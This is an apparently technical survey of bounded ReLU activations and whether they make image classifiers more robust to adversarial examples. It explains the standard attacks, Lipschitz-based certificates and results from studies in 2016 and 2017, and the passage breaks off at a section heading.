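# Bounded ReLU activations as a defence against adversarial examples, and how their robustness gains are measured

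## Bounded ReLUs, adversarial examples and the ways robustness is measured

A bounded ReLU is an activation function, the rule by which each unit of a neural network turns its input into its output. It returns zero for negative inputs, passes positive inputs through unchanged up to a ceiling, and returns the ceiling for anything larger. Engineers have used such ceilings since at least 2010, for training and hardware reasons. In 2017 three researchers at IBM proposed one as half of a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. Adding a ceiling takes almost no extra computation, and it seems plausible that limiting the size of each unit's output also limits the effect of a small change to the input.

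Whether bounded ReLUs make networks harder to fool depends a good deal on how researchers measure robustness. For most networks, nobody can directly compute the smallest input change that would fool them, so researchers use substitute measures, some of which overestimate that change while others underestimate it.

### The activation function and its ceiling

A feedforward neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the vector of numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function σ to every entry of the result:

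hᵢ = σ(Wᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the output of layer i, and h₀ is the input, such as the pixel values of an image. Training adjusts the weights W and the biases b. Without σ, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. The final layer of a classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

The usual choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(x, 0). The bounded ReLU adds a ceiling t:

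f(x) = min(max(x, 0), t)

A bounded ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, the input itself between 0 and a ceiling t, and t for anything larger. With t = 6, an input of 2 gives 2 and an input of 9 gives 6. A unit whose input is above t is saturated, so small changes to the input leave its output at t, and its gradient is zero. Saturation therefore blocks small disturbances, but it also blocks the gradient that training relies on. Hammad (2024), in *Deep Learning Activation Functions*, lists saturation among the basic training difficulties and notes that practitioners often prefer unbounded functions in the hidden layers.

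In the IBM proposal, *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) note that if the ceiling t is too small, it keeps the input from propagating through the network and reduces accuracy, while if it is too large, the function acts as an ordinary ReLU. They advise setting t according to the range of the inputs.

Researchers have introduced this function several times, for different purposes. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10*, Krizhevsky (2010) capped his units at 6 while training a network on small colour photographs, because in his tests the cap encouraged the model to learn sparse features (features that are off most of the time) earlier. This is an early use of ReLU6, the bounded ReLU with t = 6. He lowered the cap to 1 when he moved the learned features into a classifier, because he had found that a range as wide as 0 to 6 in the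 lower layers led the network to memorise its training data. The lower cap lost little resolution, since few activations had exceeded 1.

Another reason to bound the ReLU came from speech recognition. In *First-Pass Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition using Bi-Directional Recurrent DNNs*, Hannun, Jurafsky and colleagues (2014) worked with recurrent networks, in which a layer's output feeds back into the same layer at the next time step, so a large value can grow from step to step. They clipped activations at 20 to keep training from diverging, and chose 20 so that the function would act as a normal ReLU in all but the most extreme cases. In *An Efficient and Effective Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Pattern Recognition*, Liew (2016) made a more general case for stability. He argued that sigmoid-shaped activations saturate easily and leave the lower layers with too little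 gradient, whereas unbounded ones pass gradients well but can produce outputs too large for the computer's number format. He proposed a bounded ReLU as a compromise and presented it as new, although Krizhevsky had already written down the case t = 6. According to the survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), the same function later appeared again, apparently independently, under the name ReLUN.

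The best-known reason for ReLU6 today is low-precision arithmetic. Phones and embedded chips often store each activation in a few bits, which have to cover the whole range of possible values. Eight bits give 256 levels, which lie about 0.024 apart over the range 0 to 6. Over 0 to 60 they lie ten times further apart, and the rounding errors grow accordingly. *SkyNet* (2019), which describes an object detector for small devices, explains that a smaller output range needs fewer bits. *MobileNetV2* (2018), which describes an image classifier for phones, justifies ReLU6 by its "robustness when used with low-precision computation". "Robustness" there refers to rounding errors, which aren't chosen to mislead the network. An adversary picks the worst direction available, so a network can tolerate large rounding errors and still be fooled by a small adversarial perturbation.

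### Adversarial examples and the attacks that produce them

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define an adversarial example as an input x₀ plus a change δ that makes the model predict a different class than it does for x₀. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Researchers normally skip images that the model already misclassifies.

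Calling an image "slightly changed" requires a measure of the change's size, and two are common. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. For example, an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, whose values can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Shifting only one pixel by 0.9 gives a size of 0.9 in both norms, so this second change is nine times as large as the first in ℓ∞ but about a third as large in ℓ2. A robustness figure therefore means little unless it is reported with its norm and pixel scale.

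For a given model and input, the minimum distortion is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest perturbation δ that changes the model's prediction. Test-set averages sometimes use this quantity, but more often they use a proxy for it.

In a white-box attack, attackers search for such changes using the model's own weights and gradients. In a transfer attack, they build the adversarial example on a different model and use it against the target, which it often fools as well. Four white-box methods recur in the literature on bounded activations.

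The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) perturbs an input in one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's training loss with respect to the input, then moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss, so the perturbation has ℓ∞ size ε. FGSM takes very little compute, and it works well to the extent that the loss is close to linear over that distance.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient each time. If a step goes beyond the permitted distance from the original input, such as an ℓ∞ distance of ε, the attacker moves back to the nearest permitted point. Runs usually start from a random point within that distance. The iterative FGSM that Weng and colleagues used is closely related to PGD.

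DeepFool looks for a small change to the input that changes the prediction, without fixing a maximum size beforehand. At each step, it approximates the classifier as linear around the current point. Under this approximation, the distance to the boundary with another class is the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the gradient of that gap. The attack moves to the nearest such boundary and repeats the process until the prediction changes.

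The Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack treats the same search as an optimisation problem. The attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c × loss(x₀ + δ)

where the loss depends on the logits: it is positive as long as the desired wrong class trails another class, and falls to zero once the wrong class has caught up. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making it work. The attacker tries several values of c and keeps the smallest successful δ. This takes far more computation than FGSM and typically yields much smaller ℓ2 changes.

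FGSM and PGD test whether an input withstands an attack with a given perturbation budget, whereas DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Repeating FGSM or PGD at several budgets can also give a smallest perturbation. Weng and colleagues did this with iterative FGSM, using eight settings from 0.01 to 1.0 and keeping the smallest distortion for each image.

### Upper limits, lower limits and estimates

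Suppose an attack on some image succeeds with a change of size 0.50. The minimum distortion is then at most 0.50, because a change of that size demonstrably works. It may be much less, since a better attack might succeed at 0.20. Suppose also that someone has a certificate for the same image, meaning a mathematical proof that no change of size up to 0.14 alters the prediction. The minimum distortion is then at least 0.14. The true value lies somewhere between 0.14 and 0.50, and neither result narrows it further. (The numbers are invented.)

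A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion, and a proof gives a lower bound. A statistical estimate guarantees neither. It may be close to the true minimum, but the true minimum could be higher or lower.

Upper limits depend heavily on the attacker's method and effort. Weng and colleagues used two attacks on one ordinary ReLU network, with 100 MNIST images. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average ℓ2 distortion of 1.50, while iterative FGSM, which works towards a small ℓ∞ change, needed 4.44. In ℓ∞ the order reversed, with 0.455 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.288 for iterative FGSM. Only the smaller figure in each norm is informative. Weng and colleagues also attacked networks with defensive distillation, another defence of the period, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. Iterative FGSM did not succeed on every image in 50 steps, so they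 had to run 250 steps for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 500 for MNIST. Stopping at 50 would have overstated the defence's robustness.

This makes it hard to compare networks, which any claim about a defence requires. Suppose that, on the same invented image, the attack succeeds only at 0.80 against a second network with a ceiling on its activations, compared with 0.50 against the first. Both figures are upper limits on the minimum distortion, so they don't show that the ceiling raised robustness. The second network's minimum distortion could be 0.25 while the first one's is 0.40. The ceiling may only have made the attack work badly, for instance through gradient masking, where the gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist nearby. A certificate above 0.50 for the second network would show that it is more robust on this image, because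 its lower limit would then exceed the first network's upper limit. Without one, the comparison depends on how hard the attackers tried on each network.

The same bracket applies when researchers fix a budget and count images. True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly, both unchanged and under every change within the budget. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because some of the surviving images may fall to a stronger attack. Certified accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly classified and provably safe up to the budget, is a lower limit, because some images without a proof may also be safe. Suppose a model classifies 92 of 100 images correctly, an attack within the budget flips 30 of those, and a certifier proves 41 of the 92 safe. True robust accuracy then lies between 41% and 62%, and 21 images remain undecided. The image from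 before, with its attack at 0.50 and its certificate at 0.14, would count as certified at a budget of 0.10, undecided at 0.30 and broken at 0.60.

Reported accuracy under attack depends on the perturbation budget and the attack used, so a defence can look strong because the budget was too small or the attack too weak.

### Lipschitz constants and the margin guarantee

Attacks supply upper limits almost for free. Lower limits take more work, and the simplest route to one goes through the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast a function can change. A function g has Lipschitz constant L on a region if, for every two points x and y in it,

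|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L × ‖x − y‖

and L is the smallest number for which this holds. The global Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of inputs. A local Lipschitz constant covers only inputs within a stated distance R of one input x₀, and it can be far smaller, since a network may be steep somewhere and gentle around the image in question.

For a smooth function on a convex region, L equals the largest norm that the gradient reaches there. The choice of gradient norm depends on the norm used for the input. For ℓ2 changes, it is the gradient's ordinary length. For ℓ∞ changes, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because an attacker who may move every pixel by ε can combine the effects of all these changes. ReLU networks have corners where no gradient exists, but Weng and colleagues proved that the result still holds if one-sided slopes are used instead. Their proof concerns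 plain ReLUs, but it also applies to bounded ones because a bounded ReLU is the difference of two plain ReLUs, max(x, 0) − max(x − t, 0). A bounded ReLU network can therefore be written as a plain ReLU network with twice as many units.

The function to apply this to is the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. Call it g. At the original input g(x₀) is positive, and the rival cannot win until g has fallen to zero. By the definition of L, a change δ can lower g by at most L × ‖δ‖, so

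g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L × ‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than g(x₀) / L. Repeat this for every rival class, take the smallest result, and no change below that size can alter the prediction:

guaranteed radius = margin / Lipschitz constant of the margin

A margin of 2.1 and a constant of 15 give a radius of 0.14, as in the invented certificate above. A smaller local constant gives a larger radius, but the constant holds only within distance R, so the guarantee cannot extend beyond R. If the constant within R = 0.25 were 7, the quotient would be 2.1/7 = 0.30, but the guarantee would stop at 0.25.

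A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a network robust. Dividing all of a network's scores by ten divides both its Lipschitz constant and its margin by ten, but leaves every prediction and minimum distortion unchanged. An argument that a ceiling limits how far the output can move must therefore also account for the ceiling's effect on the margin. The formula also assumes that g falls at its steepest possible rate all the way from x₀ to the boundary. Real networks seldom behave like that, so the guaranteed radius usually lies well below the minimum distortion. DeepFool uses nearly the same quotient, but it produces candidate attacks rather than guarantees because it divides by the gradient at the current point instead of the largest gradient anywhere in the region.

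The margin can be read directly from the network's output, but the Lipschitz constant L is hard to determine. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid global bound, but often a very loose one. A brute-force search for the steepest point near an image is infeasible even in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit, and the ImageNet photographs that Weng and colleagues also used have 150,528. The largest gradient among randomly sampled nearby points can underestimate the true maximum but never exceed it, and an L that is too small makes the radius too large.

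Weng and colleagues tried to correct for this shortfall by extrapolating statistically from the sampled maxima, and called the resulting estimate of the lower limit the CLEVER score. This estimate can still be too high. For attacks targeting the least likely class on their bounded-ReLU network for MNIST, the average CLEVER score in ℓ2 was 3.31, but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on the same images with an average distortion of 2.35. The estimated lower limit for at least one of those images was therefore larger than a change that fooled the network.

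## What a ceiling does to a network's sensitivity in theory

Zantedeschi and colleagues argued that a bounded ReLU, which puts a ceiling on each unit's output, would limit how much a disturbance grows as it passes through a network. An ordinary ReLU passes on positive signals of any size, so a small change to the input can grow from layer to layer and become a large change in the classifier's final scores. The softmax function, which turns those scores into probabilities, can amplify the change further.

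To support the argument, they compared two limits on how far the output F(x) can move when the input changes by Δx. For a ReLU network they gave

‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ M‖Δx‖

where M is the product of the Lipschitz constants of the layers. For a bounded-ReLU network they gave

‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ t‖**1**‖

where **1** is a vector with a one for every output. In the ℓ2 norm its length is √n for n outputs, so ten outputs and a ceiling of 1 give a limit of about 3.16. Zantedeschi and colleagues pointed out that t‖**1**‖ is the tighter limit when t is small enough, and that it doesn't depend on the learned weights. They concluded that bounded ReLUs make a network more stable.

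Both inequalities hold if F ends in a bounded layer. But the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because t‖**1**‖ gives no information about small changes to the input.

### What the two limits can rule out

The limit M‖Δx‖ comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples". A weight matrix W can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of ‖W‖, its largest singular value (or spectral norm). A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most ‖W‖. Multiplying these factors over all layers gives an upper limit on M.

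Szegedy and colleagues computed the factors for AlexNet, an image classifier with eight weight layers, and found values between 2.75 and 11. Their product is about 790,000, leaving aside the pooling and normalisation steps. They cautioned that a large product doesn't imply that adversarial examples exist, but a small one guarantees that none lie nearby.

This derivation also applies to activations other than the ordinary ReLU. *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) proves the same bound for any activation that acts on each entry separately and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also states it for such activations. A bounded ReLU is one of them, since its slope is 0 or 1 everywhere. The bound M‖Δx‖ therefore also holds for a bounded network, with the same M as for a ReLU network with the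 same weights.

So both limits hold for a bounded network, and the smaller one applies. They are equal when ‖Δx‖ = t‖**1**‖ / M. For any smaller input change, M‖Δx‖ is the tighter limit, and the ceiling does not affect it.

Zantedeschi and colleagues are right that t‖**1**‖ is often the smaller number. If AlexNet's 1,000 output scores had a ceiling of 6, t‖**1**‖ would be about 190, and it would be the tighter limit for every input change with an ℓ2 norm above roughly 0.00024. But it couldn't guarantee that any prediction stays the same. All the scores would lie between 0 and t, so any two sets of scores would differ by at most t‖**1**‖. The limit therefore allows every output that the network can produce, including those in which a different class has the highest score. It also stays at t‖**1**‖ however small Δx becomes.

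In the paper's notation, F is the network including its final softmax layer, whose outputs are probabilities that sum to 1. Two such output vectors are at most √2 (about 1.41) apart in the ℓ2 norm, whatever the network's weights and whether or not its activations have a ceiling. For ten classes and t = 1, this limit is tighter than the 3.16 above, yet ordinary ReLU classifiers satisfy it and still have adversarial examples.

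If F stands for the logits instead, a final linear layer follows the last bounded one. The limit becomes ‖W‖ × t√n, where W is the final layer's weight matrix and n is its number of inputs. This limit does depend on the learned weights, because training can make W as large as necessary.

A single unit is enough to show how steep a bounded function can be. Take an input x between 0 and 1, a weight of 100, a bias of −50 and a ceiling of 1:

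f(x) = clip(100(x − 0.5), 0, 1)

The function clip(z, 0, 1) limits z to the range from 0 to 1. The output never exceeds 1, so it satisfies the bound t‖**1**‖ = 1. Yet f(0.50) = 0 and f(0.51) = 1, so a change of 0.01 in the input moves the output across its entire range. The activation has a slope of at most 1, and the factor of 100 comes from the weight. A weight of 10,000 would reduce the required change to 0.0001 without affecting the ceiling.

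Networks with bounded activations were among the first that researchers fooled with adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues trained two MNIST networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs always lie between 0 and 1. They reduced both networks' accuracy on the training images to zero with average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel (root mean square, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1). A lightly regularised linear classifier required 0.062. Bounded outputs clearly didn't prevent adversarial examples, but the figures don't show whether sigmoids helped or hurt, because they didn't test a matching ReLU network.

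### Do perturbations accumulate less under a ceiling?

Sooksatra, Hamerly and Rivas (2024), in *Is ReLU Adversarially Robust?*, again argued that ReLUs let tiny perturbations grow from layer to layer, though without relying on the inequality. They trained MNIST networks with hidden layers of 392, 196 and 98 units, capped the activations in one or all of these layers at values from 0.01 to 100, and measured the distance between the hidden outputs for clean and attacked images. Low caps gave small distances, most visibly at the capped layer.

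This result follows partly from how the distance is measured. If every unit in a layer of 98 lies between 0 and 0.01, no two outputs of that layer can be further apart than 0.01 × √98, or about 0.1. The distances between clean images of different digits shrink in the same way, and the next layer can multiply everything by 100. It would be more informative to compare how far an attack moves the layer's output with the distance between classes.

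At a single layer with given inputs, a ceiling can only reduce a difference or leave it unchanged. In later layers, it can increase a difference by preventing terms from cancelling. Suppose two units receive 2x and x, and the next layer subtracts twice the second output from the first. With ordinary ReLUs and positive x, the result is 2x − 2x = 0. With a ceiling of 1 and x between 0.5 and 1, the unit receiving 2x is saturated and the result is 1 − 2x, so the ceiling raises the absolute value of the slope from 0 to 2.

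A ceiling can therefore raise or lower a network's local slope even if the weights stay the same, and its effect is even harder to predict once training adapts the weights to it. Zantedeschi and colleagues compared two MNIST networks trained on noisy images and measured a steeper average loss gradient with the ceiling (0.0753) than without it (0.0244).

### Rescaling the weights undoes the ceiling

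More generally, a ceiling alone cannot guarantee robustness, because any ReLU network whose inputs stay within a bounded range, as pixel values do, has an exact copy made of bounded ReLUs.

The construction relies on the fact that ReLU(z/s) = ReLU(z)/s for any positive s. Take a ReLU network and find the largest value A that any of its hidden units reaches on any permitted input. This value is finite, because the network is continuous and the range of inputs is bounded. Choose s so that A/s is no larger than the ceiling t, and then change the network as follows:

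- Divide the weights of the first layer by s.
- Divide the biases of all hidden layers by s.
- Multiply the weights of the final linear layer by s.

The weights in between stay the same. Every hidden unit now outputs 1/s of its former value. This output never exceeds t, so capping it at t changes nothing. The final layer multiplies by s and recovers the original scores.

Here is the procedure on a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and a single output g, which is the margin of the predicted class over its only rival:

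h₁ = ReLU(8x₁ + 4x₂ − 2)
h₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 9x₂ + 1)
g = 2h₁ − 3h₂ + 1

Both hidden units peak at 10 (h₁ at the input (1, 1) and h₂ at (0, 1)). For a ceiling of 1, take s = 10:

k₁ = clip(0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.2, 0, 1)
k₂ = clip(−0.3x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.1, 0, 1)
g = 20k₁ − 30k₂ + 1

At the input (0.50, 0.25), the ReLU units output 3 and 1.75, and the bounded units output 0.3 and 0.175. Both networks give g = 1.75. At (0.45, 0.30), both give g = −0.45, so the same change of 0.05 per input fools both. Near the original input, g has a slope of 25 for x₁ and −19 for x₂ in both networks, so the minimum ℓ∞ distortion for each is 1.75 / 44, or about 0.040.

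The copy also has the same adversarial examples as the original everywhere else. The product of the layer norms is unchanged too, because the factor s cancels. Conversely, a ReLU network with twice as many units can reproduce any bounded network. The two activations can therefore express the same functions on bounded inputs.

The choice between two ceilings matters even less. If fₜ is f with ceiling t, then fₜ(z) = t × f₁(z/t) for every z, so we can turn a network with t = 6 into one with t = 1 by dividing its first weights and hidden biases by 6 and multiplying its final weights by 6. The new network gives the same output on every input, and the same units saturate. The advice to set t according to the range of the inputs therefore only makes sense if something else fixes the scale of the weights.

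Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) used this kind of rescaling in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*. They rescaled individual units in trained networks so that the weights could be rounded to eight bits with little loss of accuracy. For any piecewise-linear activation, they noted, scaling the input by s is equivalent to scaling the output by s and moving the kinks from c to c/s. Each channel of their network, MobileNetV2, would therefore have needed its own ceiling, so they replaced ReLU6 with the ordinary ReLU. Accuracy on ImageNet changed only from 71.72% to 71.70%, so the ceiling of 6 had little effect in that trained network.

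That isn't true of every network. *Weight Equalizing Shift Scaler-Coupled Post-training Quantization* (2020) reports that the same replacement cut accuracy from 70.60% to 55.45% in one MobileNet and from 71.87% to 64.90% in another, so these networks evidently relied on their ceilings. Together, the two results show that training determines whether a ceiling of 6 has an effect, though neither result concerns robustness.

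Sooksatra and colleagues noticed a version of the rescaling problem in sigmoid units. Multiplying a sigmoid's input by a constant narrows the range over which it responds, but they warned that training can widen that range again by shrinking the weights. The algebra above shows that capped ReLUs have the same problem, although Sooksatra and colleagues believed that they avoid it.

### When the size of the weights matters

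Rescaling doesn't change the function, but it changes the size of the weights, which affects most training methods. Weight decay, for example, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the numerical example, this sum is 183 for the ReLU version and about 1,302 for the version with a ceiling of 1. Without a ceiling, setting s = 1.9 would lower it to 94, but a ceiling of 1 requires s to be at least 10. Weight decay therefore penalises this function more heavily in the bounded network, and training may produce a different one. Starting weights and step sizes can have similar effects. These effects are reasons to expect a network trained with t = 1 to differ from one trained with t = 6, but they don't determine which is more robust.

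*Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer* (2020) proposes penalising the weights of the final layer during training. If the units feeding that layer are ReLUs, training can offset the penalty by making their outputs larger, which lowers the total loss without producing more robust features. A bounded activation prevents this. The paper uses tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, but a bounded ReLU would also limit the outputs.

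The argument is sound, but it covers only the final layer. Small final weights and bounded features limit the margin's size, but the features can still change quickly with the input, because an earlier layer may contain the steep ramp with its weight of 100. Limiting the slope too requires constraining every layer, and a network constrained this way has a small M with or without ceilings. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes bounding a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant through the size and number of its weights and the number of its layers. It also notes the criticism that such constraints may restrict the network's capabilities too much.

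### What saturation does near one input

A ceiling can still do something useful around particular inputs. Take a unit in the first layer with weights w and bias b, and an input x for which w·x + b is above t. The unit outputs t. A change δ alters its input by w·δ, and for changes of a given size the largest possible drop is ‖w‖* × ‖δ‖, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm: the ℓ2 norm of w for ℓ2 changes, and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ changes. The output therefore stays exactly at t as long as

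‖δ‖ < (w·x + b − t) / ‖w‖*

A unit's saturation distance is the size of the smallest change to x that brings the unit's input down to its ceiling. For w = (3, 4), b = 1 and x = (0.8, 0.9), the unit's input, w·x + b, is 7. With a ceiling of 6, the excess is 1, so the unit's output stays constant for ℓ2 changes to x below 1/5 = 0.20 and for ℓ∞ changes below 1/7, or about 0.14. An ℓ2 change of 0.20 in the worst direction moves x to (0.68, 0.74) and lowers the unit's input to 6. Beyond that point, the unit has its full slope of 5 again.

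*Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) describes a ReLU network as linear within a polyhedron around each input. At each face of the polyhedron, some unit switches on or off. A ceiling adds faces where units enter or leave saturation, and the saturation distance is the distance from x to one of these added faces. For a unit in a later layer, the calculation must also account for how fast the preceding layers can change that unit's input.

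Increasing w and b together while t stays fixed widens the flat part. The saturation distance then approaches (w·x + b) / ‖w‖*, the distance to where the unit switches off. The output climbs from 0 to t within a band of width t / ‖w‖*. The steep ramp is such a unit, with a band from 0.50 to 0.51. An input of 0.505, in the middle of the band, is extremely sensitive, while an input of 0.70 gives the same output under any change smaller than 0.19. Whether saturation helps therefore depends on where the data lie relative to these bands.

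### Margin and slope together

The guaranteed radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, and a ceiling can lower both. Suppose a classifier chooses a class whenever the ramp's output exceeds 0.5. At x = 0.70, a plain ReLU with the same weights outputs 20, so the margin is 19.5. Dividing by the slope of 100 gives a radius of 0.195, which is the distance to the boundary at 0.505. The ceiling cuts the margin to 0.5 but leaves the maximum slope at 100, so the radius drops to 0.005. The boundary hasn't moved, so the network is as robust as before, but the guarantee is weaker. Using a local Lipschitz constant restores most of the guaranteed radius, since the slope is zero for changes up to 0.19.

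One reason to prefer local Lipschitz constants is that a constant covering all inputs always includes the steep part of the ramp, and a ceiling's benefit can appear only in a constant that leaves this part out. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first input-specific lower limits on the change needed to alter a classifier's decision.

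With several units, a ceiling can also move the decision boundary. The direction depends on whether the saturated unit supports the predicted class or a competing class. For example, if two hidden units receive 2x₁ and x₂ and have a ceiling of 6, the first is saturated at x₁ = 4, where its input is 8.

In one classifier, the unit h₁ supports the predicted class. The margin is g = h₁ + h₂ − 6, and the input is (4, 1). In another classifier, h₁ supports the rival class. The margin there is g = h₂ − h₁ + 5, and the input is (4, 4).

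| Saturated unit supports | Activation | Margin | Local slope (ℓ2) | Minimum distortion (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | ReLU | 3 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Predicted class | Ceiling of 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Rival class | ReLU | 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Rival class | Ceiling of 6 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |

The ceiling reduces the local slope by the same amount in both classifiers, so measuring only the slope would show the same improvement in both. When the saturated unit supports the predicted class, the margin falls by more than the slope does, and the input becomes easier to attack. When the unit supports the rival class, the margin rises while the slope falls, and the minimum distortion grows nearly sevenfold.

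In any network with one hidden layer and fixed weights, a ceiling removes whatever exceeds t from each unit's output. If it affects only units that support the predicted class, it can't raise the margin at any input, so the minimum distortion can't rise. If it affects only units that support the rival class, the minimum distortion can't fall. This protection extends to rival units that start below the ceiling, because an attack can raise each one's output only to t. I think the best version of the original intuition is that a ceiling limits how much any single unit can contribute to a wrong answer. But it limits contributions to the right answer equally, and larger output weights can restore both. In deeper networks, a unit may support the predicted class along one path and oppose it along another, so no such simple rule applies.

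### The strongest case for the ceiling

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, use local saturation to prove a bound on a network's sensitivity near a given input. For a permitted size of change, they compute an interval that contains every value each unit's input can take. If the whole interval lies below zero or above the ceiling, the unit's output is constant, so they can delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Deleting rows or columns never increases a matrix's spectral norm, so the product of the reduced matrices' norms is at most the global product. With an ordinary ReLU, they can remove only units stuck at zero, but a ceiling lets them also remove units held at the ceiling.

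Their worked example has three inputs and three layers. The first two weight matrices multiply the three coordinates by 3, 2 and 1, and the last layer adds the results. The ceiling is 1, the input is (1, −1, 0), and the permitted ℓ2 change is 0.1. The global bound is 9√3, or about 15.6. Near this input, the first coordinate stays at the ceiling and the second stays at zero, so only the third affects the local bound, which is 1. Without the ceiling, the same method removes only the second coordinate and gives 9√2, or about 12.7, so most of the improvement comes from the ceiling.

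The example also shows why the bound should be compared with the margin. At this input, the network outputs 9 without the ceiling and 1 with it. If we treat the output as the margin, the ceiling shrinks the margin by a factor of nine, but it also lowers the exact local slope from about 9.06 to 1, so the ratio of margin to slope is about 1 either way. The closest input at which the output reaches zero is also at a distance of 1 in both networks. The ceiling makes a tight bound much easier to compute, but it doesn't make this network more robust.

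A ceiling makes a network more robust only if the weights keep the margin large while steep units saturate around the data, and the activation function alone does not produce such weights. Huang and colleagues therefore made the ceilings learnable and included the local bound in the training loss, with an optional term that favours units whose output stays constant under small input changes.

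## The first experiments, 2016 and 2017

A ceiling's effect depends on the weights that training produces, so only experiments can show whether it helps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tried ReLU6 in a side experiment for *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, a study of adversarial training. The following year, Zantedeschi and colleagues combined a ceiling of 1 with training on noisy images and tested the result against several attacks. Both papers report gains, but most of their experiments combined the ceiling with a special form of training, which can change robustness by itself.

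### ReLU6 in adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training means training a network partly on adversarial examples made against its current weights. Kurakin and colleagues applied it to Inception v3, a large classifier for ImageNet photographs. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions. They made these in a single step, as in FGSM, but moved each image towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

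In an appendix, they repeated the training with the ReLU replaced by ReLU6, tanh or a function they called ReluDecay. ReluDecay divides the ReLU's output by 1 + β × ReLU(x)². It is also bounded, because it rises to a peak of 1/(2√β) and then falls towards zero. The three values of β they tried give peaks of about 1.6, 5 and 15.8.

ReLU6 did not reduce accuracy on clean images, reaching 77.7% against 77.5% for the ReLU. The table shows accuracy under three white-box attacks. The attack sizes are ℓ∞ limits on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, so 2 is about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 16 is about 0.063.

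| Attack | Activation | Size 2 | Size 4 | Size 8 | Size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | ReLU | 74.6% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| One step, least likely class | ReLU6 | 71.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 74.0% |
| Iterative, least likely class | ReLU | 30.2% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Iterative, least likely class | ReLU6 | 39.8% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | ReLU | 28.4% | 23.2% | 21.5% | 21.0% |
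| Iterative FGSM | ReLU6 | 31.2% | 26.1% | 23.8% | 23.2% |

ReLU6 did slightly worse against the one-step attack, which both networks had trained on, and better against both iterative attacks. Its largest gain was 9.6 points, against the iterative least-likely-class attack at size 2. That attack took only two or three steps, each changing a pixel by 1, because the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the size limit. At size 16, the attack took 20 steps, the gain shrank to 0.3 points, and both networks classified fewer than 2% of the images correctly. A longer attack at size 2 might also have removed much of the gain.

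The gain against iterative FGSM, between 2.2 and 2.9 points, is small enough that it could come from variation between training runs. Elsewhere in the paper, Kurakin and colleagues report that another ReLU network with the same kind of adversarial training scored 30.0%, 25.2%, 23.5% and 23.2% against this attack. ReLU6 beats that network by at most 1.2 points, and not at all at size 16.

Lowering the bound didn't reliably increase robustness either. Against the iterative least-likely-class attack at size 2, the ReluDecay function with a peak of 15.8 scored 39.9%, about the same as ReLU6. With a peak of 5 it scored 36.2%, and with a peak of 1.6 it scored 47.0%. But the version with a peak of 1.6 did worse than the ReLU against iterative FGSM at every size, as did tanh. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that such activations could serve as an additional defence against iterative attacks. Their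 figures support this for small changes and short attacks, in networks that already have adversarial training. They didn't report how ReLU6 performs without adversarial training.

### Gaussian data augmentation

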